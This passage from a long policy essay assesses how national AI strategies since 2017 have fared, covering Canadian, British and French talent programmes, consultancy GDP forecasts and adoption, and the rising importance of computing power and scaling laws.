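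Canada still lost ground among the most elite AI researchers, defined as the top 0.5 percent. In 2019 it had 10 percent of them, and only the United States had more. By 2022 it had 3 percent and ranked sixth. The measure relies on papers from one annual conference and can fluctuate, but that is a big fall. The evaluators say it happened because other countries' pools grew faster, although Canada's kept growing too.

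Canadians have been less successful at owning the results. The evaluators found that many companies sell their intellectual property or move abroad, that American companies dominate purchases of Canadian AI patents, and that foreign investors supplied 62 percent of venture capital in 2022–23. The patent lawyer Jim Hinton traced patents naming researchers at the Toronto and Montreal institutes and found that most had gone to foreign companies. Part of the reason is that several of the leading professors who made Canada attractive worked part-time for Google or Facebook, and an employee's inventions normally belong to the employer.

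Graduates left too, at least before the strategy took effect. *Reversing the Brain Drain* (2018), by Zachary Spicer and colleagues, found that a quarter of recent science and engineering graduates of three leading Canadian universities were working abroad, as were about two-thirds of the software engineering graduates. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which covers AI researchers of all ages, Canada went from a strong net inflow around 2020 to a small net outflow in 2025. It still has more AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants than the United States, 76 against 65.

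Bengio helped found Element AI in Montreal in 2016. The company raised about $257 million to build AI systems for large companies but sold few of them. In 2020 the American software company ServiceNow bought it for a reported $230 million, less than investors had put in.

Cohere, which trains language models for businesses, has done much better. Gomez founded it in Toronto in 2019 with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst, who had worked in Hinton's laboratory at Google. Investors valued it at $6.8 billion in August 2025. Cohere is probably the best case for the Canadian strategy, since its founders came out of the community around Hinton and stayed in Canada. But Hinton's student Sutskever had left to help found OpenAI in San Francisco, which investors valued at $300 billion in spring 2025, more than 40 times Cohere's valuation.

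The second phase of the strategy set aside C$40 million for computing, about 9 percent of the total. Buying the machines took one to two years longer than planned, partly because so many organisations had a say and partly because equipment was scarce. The project spent none of the roughly C$619,000 budgeted for 2022–23. The government announced C$2 billion for computing in its 2024 budget, sixteen times what it had spent on the original strategy. Up to C$240 million of that went to help Cohere buy capacity in a Canadian data centre run by an American company, CoreWeave. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) has one pillar for sovereign AI infrastructure and another for scaling up Canadian AI companies.

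*Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*, by the Dais, a Canadian policy institute, credits the 2017 strategy with keeping Canada at the forefront of generative AI, but argues that the country's research leadership has not brought broad gains in innovation or productivity.

### Britain

When it launched the Sector Deal in April 2018, the UK government said Britain was home to some of the biggest names in AI, including DeepMind, SwiftKey and Babylon. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and Microsoft had bought SwiftKey, which made a predictive keyboard for phones, in 2016. Babylon, an online medical service, collapsed in 2023.

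DeepMind is strong evidence that talent matters. One of the world's few frontier labs has its head office in Britain largely because the researchers were there. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at University College London and founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. It stayed in London after Google bought it, and went on to build the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold. Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold. In 2023 DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab. Hassabis now runs the combined group, which builds Google's Gemini models, from London.

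DeepMind is not British-owned, though. Hassabis has said that he sold it because Google could supply computing power and spare him from constant fundraising. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. No British investor was likely to cover such losses for a company with hardly any outside customers. The British economy benefits from the salaries and any companies former employees start, but Alphabet decides how to use the models and keeps the profits.

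The Turing Institute has been a disappointment. It relied heavily on academics who kept their university posts, and it spread its work over many projects in health, defence, engineering and public policy. It played no significant part in developing large language models. In late 2024 more than 90 of its staff signed a letter criticising its leaders, and in July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to focus on defence and national security and hinted that its £100 million of government funding was at risk. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned that September. The institute may well do useful work in defence, but Hall and Pesenti had wanted a national centre for all AI research.

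Other British companies grew, mostly in particular applications. Wayve, which came out of doctoral research at Cambridge, develops software for self-driving cars and raised more than $1 billion in 2024. The founders of Synthesia, which generates videos of speaking avatars, included professors from London and Munich. Two Poles who had worked at Google and Palantir founded ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, in 2022. British universities mattered a good deal to Wayve and Synthesia but little to ElevenLabs.

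Stability AI, another London company, released the Stable Diffusion image generator in 2022. The method came from a German university group under Björn Ommer, which had moved from Heidelberg to Munich, and Stability contributed mainly the computing power. Some of the German researchers later founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, which builds its own image models. German professors had trained researchers who could invent a leading method, but they relied on a foreign company to pay for the computing needed to release it to the public.

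### France

France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, examined spending on the country's AI strategy in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (November 2025). The state had planned to spend €1.5 billion in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and committed slightly less than €1.3 billion. Research received €588 million, a third more than planned. Programmes for business received €114 million of a planned €390 million, and the €128 million for university courses below doctoral level was never spent. The strategy France carried out favoured research much more than the one President Macron had announced.

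According to the auditors, the money paid for 150 chairs at the four institutes, 43 elsewhere and about 300 doctoral contracts. They concluded that giving priority to research had kept France from falling behind. But only 8 percent of the institutes' chairs were international, and recruitment from abroad fell short of the government's hopes, which people in the field blamed on low salaries and a lack of help with moving. The institutes proposed six start-ups, of which three were founded.

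Two episodes in the audit count against the view that good researchers will find the right direction by themselves. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the government began to design a new AI research programme and consulted scientists widely, but generative AI did not emerge as a priority. The second episode is Bloom, an open language model released in July 2022. More than a thousand researchers from many countries worked on it and trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The auditors judged it about as good as GPT-3. Nothing comparable to ChatGPT followed, because nobody had the authority to bring together a group of companies and enough money to turn the model into a product.

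The Jean Zay supercomputer was the part of the French plan closest to the view that computing power would decide who wins. When it opened in 2019 it could perform 16 petaflop/s (one petaflop/s is a million billion calculations a second), compared with 200 for Summit, the American government's fastest machine. The government enlarged it to 37 by 2022 and later to 126. After each of the early extensions, requests for time on it still exceeded its capacity. The last expansion cost about €45 million, a modest sum compared with what the state spent on chairs and institutes.

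Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in spring 2023. By September 2025 investors valued it at €11.7 billion, more than any other European developer of language models. Choiseul France (2024), a French business think tank, cites Mensch as proof of French expertise and claims that 80 of the 220 people who matter in AI worldwide are French. It also names Yann LeCun, who then worked for Meta in New York, and Clément Delangue, who had co-founded the model-sharing platform Hugging Face there. Of the three, only Mensch was building a company with its head office in France.

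The dates make it hard to credit Mistral to the 2018 strategy. Mensch finished his doctorate in 2018, before the institutes existed, and went on to DeepMind's Paris office. Lample and Lacroix did theirs largely at Facebook's Paris laboratory, which had opened in 2015. The founders were products of France's elite schools and its long tradition of mathematics, and they learned to train large models at two American companies. In the report on its first model, Mistral thanks CoreWeave and the operators of Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy, for computing resources. The state did help later. The auditors report that the national coordinator for AI met the main founders in generative AI, often before they had set up their companies or chosen to base them in France. The number of French companies in the field went from one in early 2023 to about ten within months.

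Auditors found that investment in the European Union as a whole lagged well behind its research talent. Public and private investors were supposed to put €20 billion into AI between 2018 and 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition* (2024). Over those years, the investment gap with the United States doubled to more than €10 billion, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *European Court of Auditors warns EU risks losing the AI race* (2024).

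### Where researchers go

The talent view predicts that a country which stops attracting researchers will fall behind, and the United States will soon be a test case. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017 and 80 percent in the last year, according to the AI Index. The twelve-month rolling average of net arrivals fell from 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. These figures come from Zeki, a data company that identifies people through their papers, software and models and does not cover China.

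The fall in arrivals has not visibly damaged American companies so far. That may be because the people already in the country matter more than newcomers. The United States still has about 220,500 of the people in Zeki's count, more than four times as many as India or Germany, and fewer arrivals would take years to shrink a pool of that size. If the country loses its lead in the early 2030s, the view that talent decides who wins will look more accurate than it does now.

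Europe's position is harder to reconcile with this view. The nine countries in the count that belonged to the European Union in 2019, including Britain, together account for about 155,000 people, or 70 percent of the American figure. Yet Epoch AI lists two notable models from Europe in 2025 and 50 from the United States. The American advantage at the top of the profession explains some of this gap, but surely not a ratio of 25 to 1.

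### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of the talent strategies can accept nearly all of this and still argue that researchers were necessary but not sufficient, and that the outcome would have been worse without the programmes. On this view, Cohere would not exist without researchers in Toronto, and France could not have produced Mistral without people who knew how to train a model.

The first half of the reply is convincing. Researchers remain scarce, and the best ones have become much more expensive. In the summer of 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. A simple calculation shows why a company might do this, and also why universities lose people. Suppose that a researcher's ideas cut the amount of calculation needed for a given result by a fraction g, and that the employer's yearly bill for computing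 is C. The researcher is then worth roughly

value = g × C

If g is 5 percent, a researcher at a university that spends €1 million a year on computing saves it €50,000. The same researcher would save €100 million at a company that spends €2 billion. The rule is crude, since good research does more than save money, but it implies that researchers will go where the computing power is. A government that pays for professors while companies elsewhere buy the chips is making its graduates more valuable to those companies.

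The evidence from China also supports the first half of the reply. China trained large numbers of researchers after 2017 and now leads the world in AI publications and citations. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek's parent company had also bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export.

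The claim that things would have been worse without the programmes is much harder to judge. When Canada's evaluators asked the chairs, 61 percent said they had considered a post abroad, and 42 percent said their research would not have happened without the money. But people who depend on a grant have good reasons to call it essential, and considering a post abroad does not mean they would have taken one. The French auditors' judgement that the strategy kept the country from falling behind is reasonable, but they could not observe how France would have done without it.

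Switzerland is the nearest thing to a control, because it had no funded AI strategy in 2018. In 2025 it had 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, the most of any country in Zeki's count. Rich, well-run universities may have mattered more than AI programmes. But Switzerland had those universities long before 2018, and it pays salaries that France can't match.

Governments awarded the money through competitions, and comparing the winners with the losers could give better evidence. Researchers who narrowly won a Canadian chair are probably much like those who narrowly missed one. If the losers were far more likely to leave the country, move to industry or train fewer students, the programme made a difference. If the two groups' careers look alike, it mostly paid for what would have happened anyway. Institutes can be compared in the same way. The jury that chose the four French ones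 in 2019 turned down Paris-Saclay, one of the country's strongest universities. When France later ran a new competition for AI clusters, companies pledged more than twice the public grant to the Paris-Saclay cluster, while Toulouse, a winner in 2019, attracted about a fifth of its grant. This is only one pair, and Paris-Saclay had received other AI funding in between, but it suggests that being chosen in 2019 was not what attracted companies.

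A study could test whether computing power was the real constraint by comparing groups that got computing time early with equally good groups that had to wait. Canada's new machines arrived late, and France's Jean Zay supercomputer turned applicants away for lack of capacity, so allocation records should show which groups were which. If the groups with more computing power produced more models and companies, the money for the next hundred chairs would have done more good spent on chips. Nobody seems to have run this study, though the ministries already hold most of the data.

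### Verdict

The assumption that skilled researchers would remain scarce is *right*. The naive forecast does just as well here, because it was widely known in 2017 what companies were paying researchers. The expectation that companies would open laboratories near good universities is also *right* for Toronto, Montreal, London and Paris.

The central prediction, that the places that trained and kept researchers would lead the industry, was wrong. A ranking by research talent in 2017 would have put the United States and Europe close together and China far behind. Canada and Britain trained people who were crucial to the field, but American companies hired many of them, bought their start-ups or paid for their computing.

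The French bet on researchers was right in that France produced Mistral, a serious developer of foundation models. But Mistral's founders owed more to the older elite schools and the Paris offices of American companies than to the chairs and institutes that the 2018 strategy paid for.

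## The view that adoption by existing industries would decide who gains

A country whose researchers leave for American companies can still buy what those companies build. This made the adoption view attractive to governments without a company like Google. They expected car makers, hospitals and farms to gain more from AI than the firms that invented it, and they wanted their own industries to use it early and widely.

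### Users and inventors

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most industries can use it, it keeps improving, and users must invent further things to get the most out of it. Electricity is the usual example. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how slowly factories adopted it. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor. Productivity grew quickly only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

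William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured about 2 percent of the benefits of their innovations and that most of the rest went to consumers. If the same is true of AI, a country can do well without a leading AI company, as long as its firms use the technology.

The German government built much of its 2018 strategy around the *Mittelstand*, the small and medium-sized firms that employ more than half of the country's workers. Many are specialised manufacturers, and officials thought that their knowledge of machines, and the data from those machines, gave Germany an advantage over internet companies. The government planned to send "AI trainers" to at least 1,000 of the country's roughly three million small and medium-sized firms each year. A 2018 study for the economics ministry estimated that AI would add about €32 billion to the output of German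 manufacturing within five years, a third of the sector's expected growth.

The European Commission made a similar argument in April 2018. It noted that Europe made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots, but only a tenth of its small and medium-sized firms analysed large data sets. It proposed local centres to help these firms, and in December it added plans for companies to pool industrial data in common European "data spaces".

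India's strategy, from the government policy institute NITI Aayog, focused on health, farming, education, cities and transport. NITI Aayog wanted India to become an "AI garage" for 40 percent of the world, where companies would solve Indian problems and then sell the solutions to other developing countries. One example was a service from Microsoft and the crop research institute ICRISAT that sent farmers in Andhra Pradesh text messages telling them when to sow. In a 2016 trial with 175 farmers, yields rose by about 30 percent.

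### How the consultancies made their figures

PwC's *Sizing the prize* forecast that world GDP in 2030 would be up to 14 percent, or $15.7 trillion, higher than it would be without new AI, with gains of 26.1 percent in China and 14.5 percent in North America. *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, Purdy and Daugherty's 2016 study for Accenture, forecast that AI would raise annual growth by 2035 from 2.5 to 3.9 percent in Britain and from 2.6 to 4.6 percent in the United States. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that AI would add around $13 trillion to world output by 2030, or about 1.2 percentage points of additional growth a year.

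PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method behind the best known of these numbers:

1. PwC's economists projected the world economy without new AI, from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030, using past trends in population, investment and technology.
2. They estimated how strongly AI raises productivity. Since no country had suitable statistics on AI, they used the stock of software, databases, computers and machinery per worker from 1997 to 2015 as a substitute. One country represented each region, with Britain standing for all of Northern Europe, including Germany.
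3. They estimated how much AI companies would buy by 2030, based on a forecast of the jobs machines could replace, the wages this would save, and the trend in spending on tools that help workers. They multiplied this by the estimated effect on productivity.
4. They scored nearly 300 uses of AI by how much each would improve products, and converted the scores into extra value for consumers. For product quality, they relied on the judgement of PwC's own economists.
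5. They spread the gains along an S-shaped curve, slow at first and faster in the early 2020s, and delayed them in regions with low scores on an international innovation index.
6. They entered the results into a model of trade between seven regions. In this model, higher profits attract new firms, whose competition lowers prices and lets people buy more.

The productivity estimate works like this:

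rise in productivity (%) ≈ β × rise in AI capital per worker (%)

Here β is the elasticity PwC estimated from the historical data. With 10 percent more AI capital per worker, productivity rises by about 9 percent in China, 5 percent in North America and 2 percent in Northern Europe. The table shows how the gains divide between higher productivity and better products. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

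| Region | β | Gain from productivity, % of GDP in 2030 | Gain from better products, % | Total, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.94 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 26.1 |
| North America | 0.51 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Southern Europe | 0.20 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Developed Asia | 0.50 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 10.4 |
| Northern Europe | 0.21 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| Latin America | 0.10 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

North America and Northern Europe gain almost equally from better products, so nearly all of the difference in their total gains comes from productivity. PwC attributes this difference to Europe having a lower β and fewer jobs that machines could replace.

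China's lead depends mostly on its high β. If China had the American value of 0.51, the productivity part of its gain would fall from 13.3 to roughly 7 percent of GDP. Its gain from better products is also unusually large, partly because PwC assumed that Chinese markets were less competitive, so that new firms would push prices down further. If that gain also matched the American figure, China's total would be about 15 percent, much the same as North America's. By this rough calculation, the forecast of Chinese leadership came from the way China's economy responded to ordinary computers and machines while it was catching up with richer countries, and had little to do with Chinese AI. PwC gives catching up as the likely reason for the high β. It adjusted for long-run trends, but it still had to assume that AI would have the same effect.

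PwC also attributed China's gain to its large manufacturing sector. Yet the estimated β for Chinese manufacturing and construction was 0.44, the lowest of China's seven sectors and lower than North America's 0.60. It was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. PwC used the estimate anyway, and the sector produced the largest gain in the forecast, $2.5 trillion, mainly because of its size.

India does not appear in the table because PwC lacked the data to model any adoption there. It placed India in a "rest of world" region that benefits only through trade, so the forecast is not evidence for or against India's bet on applications.

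Purdy and Daugherty instead treated work as a list of tasks that either people or machines could do, assumed that companies would realise half of AI's technical potential, and held employment constant. They then adjusted each country's result by its "national absorptive capacity", a score for digital infrastructure, regulation and investment measured against the top performer, the United States. The American advantage was therefore partly an input to the model. Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Accelerate China’s Annual Growth Rate* (2017) forecast that AI would add 1.6 percentage points to China's growth rate by 2035, compared with 2.0 points for the United States. In the same month, PwC published a forecast that China would gain more than the United States.

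Accenture's figure also depends on treating AI as a new "factor of production" alongside labour and capital. Purdy and Daugherty calculated that AI would add $8.3 trillion to the American economy in 2035 on this assumption, and $897 billion if it raised productivity in the way earlier technologies had. They listed "unlimited access to computing power" among the conditions already helping AI grow.

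McKinsey focused on how fast companies would adopt AI. In its average simulation, about 70 percent of them would use at least one of five kinds of AI by 2030, but fewer than half would use all five fully. Early adopters could roughly double their cash flow by 2030, while companies that never adopted AI could lose about a fifth of theirs. McKinsey expected late adopters to struggle because the leaders would already have taken the opportunities and the skilled staff.

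### Adoption since 2018

By McKinsey's own measure, adoption is ahead of schedule. The AI Index reports that 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2017. The figure comes from McKinsey's survey of managers, in which a company counts as an adopter if one department uses a chatbot regularly. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents said their companies had not begun to extend AI across the whole business.

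The 88 percent figure is a poor measure of how much of the economy has changed. Official surveys, which cover small firms properly and often ask a narrower question, give much lower numbers. Eurostat found that 20 percent of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The share was 42 percent in Denmark and about 26 percent in Germany. In the United States, the Census Bureau asked firms in summer 2025 whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and about 9 percent said they had.

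German manufacturers have adopted AI faster than the European average, but their industrial strength has not made them leaders in it. Siemens now sells an assistant, developed with Microsoft using OpenAI's models, that writes code for factory machines. This fits the adoption view, since a German company added its own knowledge of factories to technology it had bought. But in 2023 China passed Germany in industrial robots per worker, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and in 2024 Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new robots.

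India has shown how much a country can gain from other people's models. In 2025 its agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers, using models from Google and the European weather centre. The "garage" has also had some successes. Qure.ai, a Mumbai company whose software screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, says it operates in more than 90 countries. Yet when the government launched a new AI programme in 2024, it set aside the largest share of the money, about 44 percent, for computing power.

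### Productivity and profits

Adoption raises GDP only if it lets people produce more. PwC's estimate is hard to check directly because it compares the real world with an imagined one without new AI. PwC also warned readers that its results showed the "size of the economic prize" and were not a growth forecast. World output grew by roughly 2.7 percent a year from 2016 to 2025, less than the 3 percent in PwC's projection without new AI, but this is weak evidence because the period includes a pandemic.

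American productivity is a better test. PwC expected AI's productivity gains in North America to come early and peak around 2025, and put them at 6.7 percent of GDP in 2030, so a gain of about that size should already have been visible in 2025. Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, a difference of about 3 percent over six years. Even if AI caused all of it, which is very unlikely because so few firms used AI before 2023, the gain would be less than half of what PwC expected.

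Surveys of workers and managers suggest a smaller effect. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers in November 2024 how much time generative AI saved them. Users reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, but because most workers did not use it, the savings came to 1.4 percent of all hours worked. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

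These findings describe systems that are out of date. The models on sale in late 2026 can do far more of a job without help than those workers used in 2024, so the next few years could look very different. An S-shaped curve also implies modest results before a steep rise, but PwC expected that rise to start in 2021 or 2022, and it did not start then.

So far, the suppliers have earned much more visible profit than the users. The chip company Nvidia had revenue of $9.7 billion in its financial year to January 2018 and about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. JPMorgan Chase is one of the most committed adopters, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI and saved about the same amount. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39 percent of respondents said AI had any effect on their company's operating profit, and most of these put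 its contribution below 5 percent.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the adoption view. When a company passes its savings on through lower prices, customers gain, but the gain does not show up as profit. Much of Nvidia's revenue also comes from large cloud companies that are buying chips for customers they hope to have. Those purchases will eventually fall if companies do not adopt AI on a large scale, so the suppliers' current profits depend partly on the expectation of widespread adoption.

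Foundation models have also weakened McKinsey's argument about early adopters. A company that trained its own customer-service system in 2018 spent years collecting examples and hiring specialists, while a competitor that waited until 2023 could rent a better system within days. Many of the systems that early adopters built lost their value, though the companies may have gained experience in reorganising their work, which is harder to buy.

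### PwC's second forecast

PwC's *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) gives three scenarios for 2035. The gain is 15 points if companies and governments deploy AI responsibly and win public trust, 8 points with less trust and co-operation, and 1 point in the pessimistic case.

The best case is roughly the 2017 figure, reached five years later. The other two are lower than anything PwC had previously considered likely. When PwC tested its original forecast in 2018, its least favourable scenario assumed that the world would take ten extra years to reach the expected level of adoption, and the gain in 2030 was still $11.2 trillion, or 9.8 percent of GDP. PwC's old baseline also included some of AI's effects through past trends, while its new baseline excludes AI. The new method therefore counts some gains that the old one left out, so the change is, if anything,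 larger than it looks.

A range from 1 to 15 reflects what was known better than a single number does. The 2018 tests varied the speed of adoption and the value of better products, but not the estimates of β, which had the most influence on which regions gained. Because these estimates were the least certain assumption, keeping them fixed made the results seem more precise than they were.

PwC now treats trust, rather than adoption speed, as the main uncertainty. That may be right, but PwC sells advice on responsible AI, and the 2025 announcement also advertises its services for companies deploying AI. Accenture and McKinsey have similar interests. Forecasts from all three firms deserve caution because high estimates of AI's value can help them sell their services.

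### Does adoption decide the long run?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best modern argument for the adoption view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He examines three industrial revolutions and argues that countries pulled ahead more by spreading general-purpose technologies across their whole economies than by inventing them first or dominating the most profitable new industry.

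Japan is Ding's most useful case for judging AI. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States because its companies then dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. But American companies used computers in far more industries, and American universities trained many more software engineers. He concludes that governments should educate large numbers of competent engineers and worry less about a small elite of inventors. He also thinks that observers overrate China because they look at its inventions and neglect how slowly new technologies spread through its economy.

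If Ding is right, it is too early to judge the strategies, which are less than ten years old. Factories took about forty years to make good use of electricity. The present dominance of chip and model companies would also be weak evidence of which countries will be richest in 2050.

However, his evidence comes from three historical episodes, and the countries in each differed in many other ways. AI also differs from electricity in ways that affect who benefits. A Danish company can use the newest American model on the day it goes on sale, which helps Denmark adopt AI quickly without building anything. But competitors elsewhere can do the same, so adoption gives a country no lasting advantage unless its firms are better at reorganising their work. Users also pay for every answer and depend on a supplier that can raise its prices, or on a foreign government that can restrict access, whereas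 a factory owner who had bought an electric motor could keep running it on local power.

Differences in adoption between countries offer a test of Ding's theory. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore used generative AI, compared with 28 percent in the United States, which ranked 24th. If wide use brings the gains, productivity in the countries that use AI most should pull ahead of that in similar countries by the early 2030s. Researchers would need to compare the same firms before and after adoption, because productive firms tend to adopt first. If the heavy users do no better, or if most of their savings go to American suppliers, the adoption view will have failed this test.

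### Verdict

The forecasts by PwC and McKinsey for 2030 and by Accenture for 2035 are not yet due, but none is on course. Accenture expected the British economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year without AI, which already looks too high, since growth was little more than 1 percent in both 2024 and 2025. A naive forecast that growth would continue at its earlier pace has so far been more accurate than all three. If AI does add 14 percent to world GDP by 2030, PwC will be right for the wrong reason, because it estimated AI's effects from those of older computers and machinery and explicitly excluded technologies that nobody had yet conceived of.

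The German estimate that AI would add €32 billion to manufacturing output by 2023 was wrong. Industrial production was about a tenth lower that year than in 2018, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and only about 12 percent of German firms used AI at all. German and EU policymakers were also wrong to assume that strength in manufacturing would bring leadership in industrial AI, as China's lead in robots shows.

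The assumption that countries could benefit from AI without building the leading models is *right*, as India's monsoon forecasts show. The prediction that users will end up with most of the gains is *not yet due*. So far the largest profits have gone to the companies that supply computing power, which Accenture had assumed would be unlimited.

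## The view that computing power would decide who wins

Most governments shared a milder version of Accenture's assumption, expecting computing power to be available when people needed it, at a price that kept falling. Hall and Pesenti wrote in 2017 that the cost of high-performance computing "continues to fall" and that it would reach more users. Their only proposal on computing power was joint purchasing, which appears in the UK government's list of their recommendations.

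Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found the same attitude in other official reports. The National Science and Technology Council mentioned computing power only in passing, as one of three causes of the AI boom, and its companion research plan recommended better chips because they would speed up progress. The Royal Society, the House of Commons science committee and the World Economic Forum treated the subject similarly. Hwang thought such reports overlooked how the design and supply of chips would affect who controlled AI.

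### Two governments that worried about chips

Chinese planners admitted in 2017 that their country lacked high-end chips, and they set targets for closing the gap. According to Hwang, the industry ministry wanted a Chinese chip by 2020 that could perform 128 trillion low-precision calculations a second, and more than 1 trillion for each watt of power. A state investment company also led a $100 million funding round for Cambricon, a chip start-up. Huawei's Ascend 910 reached 256 trillion calculations a second in 2019, twice the target, but it used about 310 watts and narrowly missed the efficiency target. A Taiwanese company manufactured the chip, and American export controls soon cut Huawei off from that supplier.

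In August 2018 AIST, a Japanese national research institute, opened the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) near Tokyo. It had 4,352 Nvidia GPUs and a top speed of about 550 petaflop/s in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. Universities and companies could use it.

ABCI was larger than the AI of 2018 required. OpenAI later used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing to train GPT-3, which is the work a machine running at one petaflop/s would do in 3,640 days. At a third of its top speed, ABCI could have done the same work in about 20 days, though it would have taken longer in practice because splitting one model across thousands of chips is difficult. The Japanese state therefore owned a computer large enough to train GPT-3 two years before the model appeared. AIST shared the machine among many projects, which was sensible when nobody had shown that a single enormous model was worth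 building.

### The case for computing power in 2018

A few people did expect computing power to matter much more. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated how many calculations researchers had used to train well-known systems since 2012. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise they used a simple product:

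computing used = number of chips × speed of each chip × days of training × share of top speed reached

OpenAI's example was AlexNet, the program with which Hinton's group won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Training it took two GPUs five to six days, which comes to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days if the chips ran at a third of their top speed. Counting operations gives 0.0054. The two methods agreed less closely for some other systems, but OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

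By late 2017 the largest training run, for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, had used about 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet. The amount had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. If it had followed Moore's law, under which chips double in capacity every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold in that time. Better chips explained a small part of the difference, but most of it arose because researchers had found ways to use more chips at once and their employers had been willing to pay for them.

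Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for several more years. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Cost would eventually stop the trend, and sooner than this gap suggested. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018, the number of calculations grew tenfold a year, and the price of each calculation fell by a quarter a year, that hardware would cost $1 trillion in about six years. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) raised the problem of affordability within two months.

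Growth in the computing used for the largest training runs slowed almost at once. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a critical note on the OpenAI analysis, found that this computing doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth continued, though, and Google used about eight times as much computing for its PaLM model in 2022 as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Over the longer term, the computing used to train notable models has doubled about every five months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), which takes the figure from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. That is slower than the 3.4 months in OpenAI's analysis but still more than fivefold growth a year.

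Hwang reached a similar view of computing power for a different reason. In 2018 a company needed data and skilled people to build an AI product, and both were hard to get. He noticed that researchers were learning to use computing power in their place. They trained robot arms on virtual objects instead of real ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without records of human games. Other programs searched automatically for good neural network designs, which reduced the need for experts. A company with enough computing power could simulate tractors instead of collecting the years of data that a farm machinery manufacturer might own.

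He concluded that companies like Google and Facebook, which already had large amounts of computing power, could enter industries where they had no data. Other companies would then rent AI from a handful of technology firms. He also expected governments to compete over chips, because ideas, software and people cross borders easily, while chip factories are few, large and fixed in place.

Hwang did not foresee how expensive computing would become. He described it as increasingly a commodity that anyone could rent, unlike data, which stayed costly. He also thought that transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another, might reduce the need for computing power. Foundation models are transfer learning on a very large scale. They reduced the computing power that each user needs to adapt a model to a task, but greatly increased what the original developer needs.

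### How scaling laws turned money into capability

In 2018 it was still a gamble to spend millions on one training run. Kaplan and colleagues, whose results on text have already come up, gave companies a way to estimate the return. They trained many language models of different sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, text or computing. For computing, the rule is approximately

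prediction error ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the number of calculations in training, provided that the developer also increases the model's size and the text in suitable proportions. Multiplying C by ten cuts the error by about 11 percent. Multiplying it by a thousand cuts the error by about 29 percent.

Even these small improvements can matter, because a model predicts text a little better partly by getting better at the skills used to produce it, such as grammar, arithmetic or programming. Given a few written examples, GPT-3 could do many tasks that its smaller predecessor GPT-2 could not do reliably. Kaplan and colleagues could not predict which abilities a given drop in error would bring, and researchers still find this hard.

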